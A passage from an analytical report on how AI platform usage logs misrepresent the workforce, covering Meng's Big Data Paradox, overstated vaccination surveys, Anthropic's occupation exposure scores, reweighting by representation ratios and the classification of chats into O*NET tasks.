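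Suppose the trait of interest is having an office job. The sample average is the share of recorded people who have one, and the population average is the share of all adults who do. The other terms are:

- *f*, the fraction of the population that the data source records
- *σ*, the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which for a yes-or-no trait is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who have it
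- *ρ*, the correlation, across the whole population, between having the trait and being recorded, which Meng calls the data defect correlation

The identity follows from algebra alone. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between the trait and being recorded, divided by *f*. The covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of being recorded is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that standard deviation by *f* gives the middle term.

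Setting the squared error equal to that of a simple random sample shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate on average:

effective sample size ≈ (*f* / (1 − *f*)) × (1 / *ρ*²)

Suppose an AI platform records 20 million of a country's 210 million adults, and the correlation *ρ* is 0.05. Then *f* / (1 − *f*) is 20/190, or 0.105, and 1/*ρ*² is 400. Their product is about 42, so the 20 million records are about as informative as a random sample of 42 people.

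Even a correlation of 0.05 matters when the platform records less than a tenth of the population. The table shows what different correlations mean for this platform if half of all adults have the trait.

| Correlation | How much likelier people with the trait are to be recorded | Measured share (true share 50%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3% | 50.8% | 4,211 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 51.5% | 1,053 |
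| 0.05 | 36% | 57.7% | 42 |
| 0.10 | 89% | 65.4% | 11 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the platform records 11.0% of people with the trait and 8.1% of people without it. AI users differ from other adults much more than this in some respects, including occupation. Someone who treated the 20 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points, when the actual error is 7.7 points. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox", because more data make people more confident in a wrong answer.

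A larger platform wouldn't necessarily help. If it grew to 40 million users and people with the trait were still 36% more likely to be recorded, the measured share would still be 57.7% and the effective sample size would still be 42, though the correlation would rise to 0.075. Adding the kinds of people the platform misses would help much more than adding users like those it already has.

If records were nearly complete, with 98% coverage, a correlation of 0.05 would produce an error of less than 0.4 percentage points. With the 80% coverage that the agency asked about, however, the same correlation would reduce the effective sample size to 1,600. A random survey of 5% of 210 million adults would include 10.5 million people and, if they all answered, would be far better.

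In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of only about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same framework to the 2024 election. It shows that in a close race, if the correlation and the fraction sampled stay fixed, the error grows relative to the reported margin of error as the sample gets larger.

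The identity is hard to use because nobody can calculate *ρ* from a platform's own records, which include only people who were recorded. An analyst has to estimate it from outside data or try a range of plausible values. The older "effective sample size" that pollsters often report won't reveal the problem either. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that it reflects the extra variance from weighting but not the remaining selection bias.

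Reweighting can reduce *ρ*, but like the raking in the RPS, it can't correct differences within a group. The ONS adds that weights make data more representative only if they use variables that predict the outcome.

### The surveys that overstated vaccination

Statisticians could test large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination unusually well because the US government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overstated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents was much closer. In a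 preprint, Bradley and colleagues calculated that the 250,000 Facebook responses were no more informative about national uptake than a random sample of 20.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in India, where the Facebook survey was even less accurate. With about 25,000 responses a week, its average error was 37 points. Only 40% of Indian adults used Facebook, compared with 87% of Americans, and 76% of the Indian users were men. The survey was weighted by age and sex, yet men still made up 66% of the weighted sample, possibly because people share accounts or misreport their sex on Facebook. The weights did not include education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

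AI platforms face the same difficulties. People share accounts, profiles are unreliable, and users differ from non-users in ways that age and sex don't capture. But small, carefully designed surveys can also be inaccurate. An Indian telephone survey that used random sampling and collected about 2,700 responses a week was off by 14 points on average, probably because the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

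### When a biased series still gets the trend right

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the US Facebook survey, objected that it was meant to detect changes and local outbreaks, not to estimate national levels. Their paper *Big data, big problems* (2021) shows that the survey served that purpose fairly well. Within most states, its vaccination estimates rose closely in line with the official figures. By early May 2021, its ranking of states had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. A random sample would have needed thousands or tens of thousands of people, depending on the week, to rank the states equally well, so the figure of 20 applies only to the national level.

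A trend can survive bias because the bias appears on both sides of the comparison:

measured change = true change + change in bias

A bias cancels out of estimates of change only if it stays the same size, and it can grow even when people's willingness to answer a survey doesn't change. In Reinhart and Tibshirani's example, half of an imaginary population is keen on vaccines, and the rest are half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. The keen half therefore makes up 80% of respondents, and the survey estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. When the true rate rises from 15% to 60%, the estimate rises from 18% to 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, so the survey shows a rise of 54 points instead of 45.

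In this example, the percentage growth is right because both rates quadruple, but the change in percentage points is too large. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the bias is a constant number of percentage points or a constant proportion. If it's neither, both measures of growth will be wrong.

German surveys suggest that the direction of survey error can change over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 estimates of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 with official figures. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated vaccination, while most of the later surveys overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a later one would therefore probably have overstated the rise. However, these were different surveys, and one that kept the same method might have been more consistent.

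An AI platform's bias is less likely to stay constant than the US Facebook survey's. Most American adults already used Facebook in 2021, whereas AI platforms have been adding large numbers of people who differ from their early users. Suppose half of adults have office jobs, and these office workers go from being 36% more likely than other adults to use the platform to being 10% more likely. Their share of the platform's users falls from about 58% to 52%, even though their share of the adult population hasn't changed.

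Comparisons over short periods within a stable product are safer. A sudden rise in tax questions before a filing deadline is almost certainly real, because the user base can't change that much in a few weeks. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the US Facebook survey was as informative as a larger random sample when they used it to estimate changes between successive periods, or differences between men and women, than when they used it to estimate the overall vaccination rate.

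A ranking is reliable only if the bias is similar across the things being ranked, or at least small compared with the differences between them. The Facebook survey ranked states poorly in March 2021, when their vaccination rates were close together, and better once the rates had spread out. Microsoft's estimates can therefore support the claim that people in Singapore use AI more than people in India, but not the claim that the United States ranks 21st rather than 18th.

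Meng's identity and most of these arguments also assume that each record is correct. If a classifier wrongly labels a conversation as work, that error would remain even if the platform recorded everyone. Reinhart and Tibshirani warn of a similar problem with survey answers, and point out that two large errors can cancel and make a bad survey look accurate.

### Who controls the figures

Even a company with excellent data decides what to count, what to leave out and when to publish. Google chose to leave paid API text out of ATLAS, and when Ramp changed its method, a different AI company appeared to lead. These choices may not have been self-serving, but outsiders can't easily check. AI companies also have a commercial interest in showing that adoption is widespread and, probably, in not being the first to document job losses. A related concern raised at the AEA session is that studies of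 individual firms could understate displacement if firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data.

Goldschlag adds that a company can stop publishing statistics whenever publishing them no longer benefits it. ADP suspended its report for a summer, and in 2015 Google stopped publishing Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches. A forecaster who depends on a company's series could lose it just when AI's effects become large enough to embarrass the company.

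The government is nonetheless becoming more dependent on these companies. In August 2026, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the Labor Department had signed memorandums of understanding with technology firms, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. "The government does not have the data," he told Axios. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. The data would supplement official statistics, and Sonderling promised to make the findings public.

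Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep up with a changing economy, and in summer 2026 he launched a task force to find more timely data for policymakers. Falling response rates have made BLS surveys less precise. This strengthens the case for private data, but it also makes those data harder to check, because analysts would need the surveys to do so.

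Official statistics also face outside pressure. President Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the jobs figures, and an executive order changed the name of AI in the Census Bureau's business survey. Sonderling told Axios that a large downward revision to job growth had damaged trust in the BLS. But revisions are part of benchmarking, and a company that never revises its usage index may have nothing to check it against.

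Sonderling promised to publish the findings, but these need not include the data or the method. Axios doesn't report what the agreements require, and a memorandum of understanding often commits its signatories to little. To produce dependable statistics, an agency would need the companies to cover all their products, including paid API and business use, and to report people as well as accounts and conversations. The companies would also need to give notice before changing a definition and run the old and new versions side by side for several months. A similar overlap would have let the Census Bureau measure the break that its new question caused in November 2025.

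The agency would have to set the definitions and release dates itself, and publish results without needing the companies' approval. A data agreement with a minimum term of several years, and notice before any withdrawal, would protect the series from a change in business strategy. In return, the companies would reasonably want guarantees that the agency would keep the records confidential and use them only for statistics. Any method for protecting privacy would also need to stay stable, since the noise the Census Bureau added to its 2020 census figures led to a long dispute over their accuracy.

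The most valuable term would be the right to survey a random sample of each platform's account holders. With their permission, the agency could compare their answers with their logs, much as Groen compared two reports from the same business. It could then estimate how many people share an account, how many have several and how often the classifier mistakes personal use for work. By asking a random sample of all adults the same questions, the agency could also learn how users differ from other adults and calculate the correlation that no company can calculate from its own records.

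## Which workers the logs represent, and how that changes job estimates

Economists already use platform logs to score occupations, then check whether the high-scoring ones are losing jobs. The best-known scores come from *Labor market impacts* (March 2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, and are based partly on Claude's logs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, uses Claude's logs to estimate effects on wages and employment in 321 occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses them to calibrate a new exposure index. These scores depend partly on who uses Claude, so the job estimates may too.

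### How Anthropic scores an occupation

Massenkoff and McCrory call their score "observed exposure". It starts from a rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, which gives a task 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. They then check whether people bring the task to Claude for work, using logs from August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, give the rule for a task that passes both tests:

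task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of the task's use that is automated)

A task scores zero if the rubric rates it below 0.5 or if it appears in fewer than about 100 conversations. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, with more weight on those that take up more of a worker's time.

Suppose a legal assistant spends 50% of the week drafting letters, 30% meeting clients and 20% searching files. If 40% of the letter drafting on Claude is automated, drafting scores 0.7. A language model can't meet clients, and too few people ask Claude to search files, so both tasks score zero. The occupation's score is 50% of 0.7, or 0.35.

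Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, although they would score 94% on the rubric alone. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and bartenders.

The 100-conversation threshold and the half weight are judgement calls. Anthropic found that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternatives, but the alternatives it lists concern how to apply the rubric and process Claude's logs. They can't show whether the ranking would change with a different company's users.

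### What the scores show about jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their exposure scores with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 points lower. One standard deviation of exposure, about 12 points, therefore goes with projected growth about 0.7 points lower. The rubric alone had no such relationship with the projections, which makes the usage data look valuable.

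They found no clear effect on unemployment. Using the Current Population Survey, they compared workers in the most exposed quarter with the 30% whose occupations score zero for exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that the comparison could detect a change of around 1 percentage point. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026; not the Harvard statistician Meng) re-estimated the change with the same scores and found that the exposed group's rate had risen by 0.21 points relative to the other group's, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but a rise of half a point is possible.

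McCrory repeated the comparison in summer 2026 with newer government data and reached the same conclusion, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result they describe as barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education, so they would not be counted as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

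The groups in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those in occupations with an exposure score of zero and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything that affected well-paid office jobs after 2022, such as higher interest rates or a slump in technology hiring, could look like an effect of AI.

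### Whose work appears in the logs

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested whether estimates like these depend on which platform supplies the data. For each occupation, they calculate a representation ratio:

*ψ* = (occupation's share of the platform's conversations) / (occupation's share of employment)

A ratio of 1 means an occupation appears on the platform in proportion to its size. Computer occupations account for 32.3% of Claude's chat conversations and 3.4% of US employment, so their ratio is 9.5. For food preparation, the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, and the ratio is 0.08. The table uses February 2026 data, with ratios calculated from the rounded shares.

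| Occupation group | Share of employment | Share of Claude chat | Chat ratio | Share of Claude API | API ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
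| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Transportation and moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The ratio measures conversations rather than people, although Yin and Ogut describe it as the make-up of the platform's user base. It also depends on how often each person uses the product and on which occupation the classifier assigns to each conversation. Managers therefore look underrepresented, with a ratio of 0.6, although they made up 23% of the users who answered Anthropic's survey.

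Survey data give a rough idea of how much these other factors matter. In the RPS in late 2024, 55% of computer workers and 10% of food preparation workers had used generative AI at work, about a sixfold difference. In the Claude logs, the representation ratio of computer occupations is about 120 times that of food preparation. The remaining factor of about 20 must come from heavier use by each person, a preference for Claude over other products, the way conversations are assigned to occupations, or changes since 2024. In the same survey, 12% of people who used AI at work used Claude, compared with 73% who used ChatGPT.

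### Why more conversations don't remove the error

In Yin and Ogut's framework, a score from platform logs has three parts:

measured exposure = *ψ* × true exposure + *η* + *u*

The first part is true exposure multiplied by the representation ratio. The second, *η*, reflects selection within an occupation, meaning that the tasks people bring to the platform may not be typical of their job. The third, *u*, is random noise.

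Suppose AI could help with 80% of the work in one occupation and 20% in another, so the first is four times as exposed. If their representation ratios are 9.5 and 0.08, multiplying gives measured figures of 7.6 and 0.016, and the first appears 475 times as exposed. A sample ten times as large would reduce the noise but leave the ratios the same, because the bias comes from who gets recorded, as in Xiao-Li Meng's identity.

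The error is also tied to exposure itself, because the occupations that appear most often in the logs tend to be those where AI is most useful. Economists call this non-classical measurement error. Ordinary random error in a score makes its estimated effect smaller, but this kind can make the effect smaller or larger. According to Yin and Ogut, the estimate in a large sample approaches

*β* × *λκ* / (*λ*²*κ* + 1)

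Here *β* is the true effect, *λ* is how much the measured score rises on average when true exposure rises by one unit, and *κ* is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. Suppose the true effect is −1 and *κ* is 4. The estimate is −0.80 when *λ* is 1, −0.47 when *λ* is 2, and −1.00 when *λ* is 0.5. Two researchers using the same employment data and method could therefore get different estimates because their scores came from different platforms.

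### One regression, ten exposure measures

To test this, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten exposure measures. Their data came from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. They used 13.1 million records of wage and salary workers aged 16 to 64, from 2015 to 2024. The regression asks whether employment in more exposed occupations changed differently after 2022:

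employment = *β* × (exposure score × after 2022) + occupation, state and year effects + personal characteristics

They standardised each score, so *β* is the change in employment for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

| Exposure measure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
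| Observed exposure, February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Claude chat share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude chat share, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude chat share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Claude API share, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| Claude API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

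An estimate of −0.139 means about 1.4 fewer people in work per thousand. Yin and Ogut say the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9, which is the largest (−0.222) divided by the smallest they did not reweight (−0.116). Including the reweighted measures raises the factor to 22.

Yin and Ogut reweight each score by dividing it by the occupation's representation ratio. This reduced the estimate for observed exposure by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate fell by 42% and remained statistically significant. They expected the Copilot estimate to change less because Copilot's usage is closer to the make-up of the workforce. With only two measures, though, that prediction had a 50% chance of being right by luck.

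They also calculated observed exposure twice, once from Claude's chat data and once from its API data. The two versions gave opposite signs in all three periods for which both were available.

| Usage data | Chat | API | Chat, without 2020–21 | API, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

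Both channels use the same models and classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the user base. But none of the API estimates is statistically significant, and the simpler measures in the first table, based on each occupation's share of conversations, give negative estimates for both channels. Excluding the pandemic years swaps the signs in August and November 2025.

The choice of platform also changes which workers count as exposed. Yin and Ogut found that fewer than half of the occupations in the top quarter by Copilot's score were also in Anthropic's top quarter. Even within Claude's chat data, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking between December 2024 and February 2026. A finding that unemployment hasn't risen among "the most exposed workers" could therefore be about quite different people depending on the source.

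### How far the employment estimates can be trusted

The pandemic seems to explain most of the original estimate for observed exposure, which falls from −0.139 to −0.003 without 2020 and 2021. Many cooks and bartenders lost work in those years, while most programmers kept their jobs. If the years before 2023 include the pandemic, the return of cooks and bartenders to work looks like a relative decline for programmers. The 93% reduction is also hard to interpret, because without those years there was almost no effect to reduce.

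This kind of regression also assumes that exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed similar paths without AI. Researchers check this by looking at whether their paths already differed before the technology arrived. Yin and Ogut report in their robustness section that six of the ten measures fail this check, but elsewhere in the paper they report that all seven measures they tested passed. If occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, the later estimates can't isolate the effect of AI.

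The employment data also end in 2024, while Anthropic's first usage data date from December 2024 and its latest from February 2026. The estimate for the February 2026 chat shares therefore relates employment in 2023 and 2024 to what people did with Claude more than a year later. Claude Code's launch in 2025 may have changed which occupations appear in the logs, but it can't have affected jobs in 2023.

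The estimates are also less precise than they look. Yin and Ogut allow for similarities between workers in the same state, but everyone in an occupation has the same score, so similarities within occupations matter more. In a check that grouped workers into 22 broad occupations, none of nine estimates was statistically significant. A formal test narrowly failed to reject the possibility that all ten measures have the same effect on employment, though it did reject this for wages and labour-force participation. The samples also differ in size, from 8.6 million records for observed exposure to 12.3 million for Copilot, because some scores could not be matched to every occupation.

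These problems weaken conclusions about AI's effect on jobs more than they weaken the warning about platform data. The choice of score still matters if two scores produce different estimates because one happens to follow the pandemic recovery more closely. But these problems make it hard to attribute the differences to the user base alone. For example, the estimate based on Claude's chat shares grew from −0.116 to −0.222 as the usage data became more recent, while the estimate Yin and Ogut got by putting each release into Anthropic's formula shrank from −0.113 to −0.083.

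### Projected growth under different scores

Yin and Ogut also repeated Anthropic's comparison with the government's employment projections. With the original scores, each additional standard deviation of exposure is associated with projected growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade. After reweighting, this difference falls 45%, to 0.38 points. Results using other measures are very different. The margins of error below are 95% intervals based on the paper's standard errors.

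| Exposure measure | Difference in projected growth, 2024–34 (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.70 | ±0.35 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.38 | ±0.34 |
| Claude chat share, December 2024 | +0.43 | ±0.66 |
| Claude chat share, February 2026 | −0.68 | ±0.56 |
| Claude API share, February 2026 | +0.34 | ±0.71 |
| Copilot score | −1.50 | ±0.47 |
| ChatGPT | +1.74 | ±0.27 |
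| AI use at work, from the RPS | +1.67 | ±0.90 |

The ChatGPT result is less precise than it looks. OpenAI published figures for only five broad occupation groups, so every occupation in a group gets the same score.

The survey result is harder to dismiss because it comes from workers and doesn't depend on one company's users. It covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents, but random error from small samples would normally pull an estimate towards zero, not reverse its sign. It is more likely that the survey and Anthropic measure different things. Bick and colleagues found the highest adoption in management, business, finance and computing, and a manager who uses AI for anything at work counts as a user. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, gives more weight to automated tasks, and customer service representatives and data entry keyers rank near the top. Employment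 may well grow in occupations where people choose to use AI and shrink in those where it takes over tasks.

These figures are based on projections, so they are not evidence that AI has reduced employment. Government analysts may already have accounted for AI in their projections. If so, a correlation with exposure would partly show that two groups of experts agree about which jobs are vulnerable. Anthropic also notes that past projections added little to what an analyst could have predicted by extending existing trends.

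### What dividing by the ratio does

Reweighting has a more basic problem when it is applied to an occupation's score. The simplest platform measure is the occupation's share of conversations. Dividing this by the representation ratio gives

platform share / (platform share / employment share) = employment share

The platform data cancel out, leaving only the size of the occupation. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this, so they reweight only scores that also contain a judgement about tasks.

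Observed exposure contains such a judgement, but dividing it by the ratio probably corrects too much. The framework assumes that the score grows in proportion to an occupation's presence on the platform. In Anthropic's formula, a task passes the threshold at about 100 conversations, and further conversations don't raise its score unless they change the automated share. An occupation that appears ten times as often may have a few more tasks over the threshold, but its score doesn't become ten times as large.

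Suppose one occupation has a score of 60% and a ratio of 10, while another has a score of 3% and a ratio of 0.05. After division, the first scores 6% and the second 60%, so an occupation in which people use Claude for almost nothing appears ten times as exposed. Yin and Ogut's reweighted ranking shows signs of this. Statistical assistants fall 340 places, and the top three are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all large occupations. Customer service representatives already ranked high in Anthropic's original scores, but cashiers did not.

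The ratio also reflects real differences in AI use. Even in a log of every AI conversation in the country, computer workers would account for a much larger share of conversations than of employment, because they use AI more. Yin and Ogut found that occupations with higher ratios do report more AI use in the RPS, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39. Dividing by the ratio therefore removes real differences in use along with the selection bias.

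### Why the bounds may not contain the true effect

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. They conclude that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowers projected growth by 0.38 to 0.70 points. For employment, the range is 0.01 to 0.14 points. This approach, called partial identification, gives all the values that fit the data and a stated assumption, rather than a single estimate.

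Reweighting corrects for which occupations appear on the platform, but not for which tasks workers in those occupations use it for. Yin and Ogut assume that these two selection effects bias the estimate in the same direction. They find this plausible because early adopters may come from the occupations where AI helps most and also use it for the tasks where it helps most. Checking this assumption requires data on how all workers, including non-users, divide their time between tasks.

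Even if both errors push the estimate in the same direction, as assumed, the true value may lie outside the range. Suppose the true difference in projected growth is 0.20 points, selection within occupations adds 0.18 and selection between occupations adds 0.32. The original estimate is then 0.70, and reweighting removes 0.32, leaving 0.38. The true value is below the entire range of 0.38 to 0.70. The range would contain it only if selection within occupations instead lowered the estimate, by no more than 0.32.

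The formula behind the framework instead suggests that the true difference is at least 0.70. When scores are standardised, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between measured and true exposure. That correlation can't exceed 1, so any imperfect score would make the effect look too small. This relies on another of Yin and Ogut's assumptions, that errors in the score have no separate connection with the outcome, which could easily be false.

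The true value could therefore fall outside the range of 0.38 to 0.70, depending on how the errors arise. The range also ignores sampling error, which alone could put the reweighted estimate anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.72. It is safer to read the two figures as a test of how much one adjustment changes the result.

### Who would get the retraining money

Yin and Ogut consider two rules for dividing an imaginary $10 billion retraining fund among occupations. One uses each occupation's share of Claude's chat conversations, and the other uses its share of employment. They calculate that the first rule would send $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median wages and a high share of graduates, and that the second would send this money mainly to middle-wage occupations.

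Based on the shares in the earlier table, computer occupations would get about $3.2 billion under the platform rule and $340 million under the employment rule, while transportation workers would get $20 million and $890 million. The platform rule is a poor way to find workers at risk, since it gives the most money to people who already use AI heavily. But the employment rule isn't based on AI use or risk at all. The $3.87 billion therefore measures how much the mix of occupations in Claude's conversations differs from the mix in the workforce, not how much money would go to the wrong people.

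A more sensible rule would multiply the number of workers in an occupation by their estimated exposure. An occupation with a million workers and 10% exposure would then count a third more than one with 100,000 workers and 75% exposure. The rule would still miss workers whose employers had already automated their tasks, since those workers no longer appear in the chat logs.

### What reweighting can repair

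Reweighting works well for averages across the workforce. Suppose 60% of programmers' conversations are automated and 30% of clerks' are. If programmers account for 80% of the log and clerks for the rest, the overall figure is 54%. If the workforce has four clerks for every programmer, weighting by employment gives 36%. Reweighting changes how much each occupation counts but not the figure for either one, so 36% is the right average for the two together if the logged conversations are typical of each occupation.

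Like raking, this reweighting can't correct the figures for individual occupations, since the clerks who use Claude may differ from other clerks. If there are too few conversations about cooking to meet the threshold, no weighting can provide information about cooks. Reweighting also can't turn task coverage into a measure of time spent using AI. As Meng and Chen point out, observed exposure doesn't measure hours of use, so a task that workers do with AI once a month can count as much as one they do with AI every day.

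Steele and Cruz built a score from both Claude and ChatGPT data, then averaged it with four other exposure measures. Averaging reduces errors that differ between sources, such as Claude's large share of programming, but not those they have in common, such as the scarcity of manual workers. Researchers can also run the same analysis with several scores. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, did this with five measures from four research papers and reached similar conclusions about jobs with each. So a finding of little or no effect may depend less on the choice of score than an estimate of a small effect does.

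To correct the scores themselves, researchers need to know what share of workers in each occupation use AI, and how often, for how long and for which tasks they use it. The RPS collects some of this information, but its sample is too small to provide it for most occupations. To reach 100 people in an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand, a random survey would need about 100,000 workers, nearly 30 times as many as take part in each wave of the RPS.

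## How conversations are assigned to tasks and occupations

Reweighting assumes that each conversation is matched to the right occupation. Chatbot companies seldom know their users' occupations, so they use a language model to infer a task from the text, then look up in O*NET which occupations do that task. A mistake at either step causes errors in the occupation scores that economists use.

### From a chat to a task, and from a task to a job

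Anthropic's first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), matches conversations to tasks in O*NET. O*NET describes nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to fit in a single prompt for the model used, so Claude arranged them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. A small model first discards conversations that couldn't involve any occupational task. For each remaining conversation, Claude picks the best-fitting branch at each level until it reaches one task.

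O*NET links each task to one or more occupations, and Handa and colleagues divide a shared task's conversations equally among them. If 900 conversations match a task shared by three occupations that employ 800,000, 90,000 and 10,000 people, each occupation gets 300. The average worker in the smallest occupation then appears to use Claude for this task 80 times as much as the average worker in the largest.

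OpenAI instead gives its model a list of O*NET's 332 intermediate activities and asks which one best fits the user's messages. One example in the instructions is "french revolution causes", which the model should classify as researching historical or social issues. A historian or a first-year student could type those words, and OpenAI's separate label for work messages doesn't show what the work is.

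Microsoft lets a conversation match several activities and divides its weight equally among them. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot for businesses, most conversations involved more than one activity. Assigning only one label to each conversation leaves out its other activities, although Handa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation.

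### Why the text rarely reveals the job

Many O*NET tasks combine a basic activity, such as analysing data, with the purpose it serves in a particular job. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. In O*NET, this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise". If the conversation contains only some numbers and a question about them, a classifier may assign it to the task of analysing data to identify trends. O*NET doesn't list that task for economics professors, so the conversation is counted under other occupations.

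The user may not be working. Handa and colleagues point out that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals. After they discarded conversations with no occupational task, 23% of the rest still weren't for work. Many of these conversations still counted towards an occupation, so someone planning a holiday added to the figures for travel agents.

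People often leave out their job even when they describe themselves. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, two researchers read the profiles of 200 Twitter users and could identify an occupation for only 66. A request to shorten an email usually contains even less information about the user's occupation.

### What the companies' tests leave out

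Anthropic tested its labels on 150 conversations that users had submitted feedback on, since its privacy policy allows staff to read those. Reviewers found the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual tasks.

Judging whether a label is acceptable is easier than choosing one without seeing the model's answer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which classified AI agents' software tools rather than chats, used the harder test and found 78% agreement between people and Claude. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other less than 70% of the time at the more detailed levels of classification.

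According to a review of *How People Use ChatGPT* on the Thoughtful Technologist blog, OpenAI tested its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The people who labelled the conversations often disagreed about the topic, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if two people agree on half of all conversations and would agree on a tenth by chance, their kappa is 0.44.

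For Microsoft's study of the free Copilot, Tomlinson and colleagues tuned their system on 95 conversations and set aside another 100 to test it after finishing the full analysis, which guards against tuning it to the test. They report that their human raters agreed more than two raters in an earlier study, but those two had a kappa of only 0.27. *AI in the Enterprise* relies on the validation from the free Copilot study, although people may write differently to a business product.

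Google tested its classifier for work use on artificial conversations. Whoever writes such a conversation knows which label it should get, so the text probably contains clearer clues than a real request would.

None of these tests compares the label with the user's actual job. A human reviewer who reads the professor's request sees the same numbers and question that the model was given, so their labels can agree and both be wrong.

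The samples are also too small to show which tasks are wrongly assigned most often. Anthropic's 150 conversations can cover at most 150 of 19,530 tasks. If a classifier is 86% accurate, the wrong labels (14%) could be spread evenly across tasks, and no task's share would change much. But they could also all name the same general-purpose activity, which would raise its measured share from a true 2% to 16%.

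### Turning adoption rates into usage shares

Bick and colleagues started instead with each worker's occupation. They pooled four waves of the RPS, from August 2025 to May 2026, in which a total of about 13,900 workers reported which of their listed activities generative AI regularly helped with.

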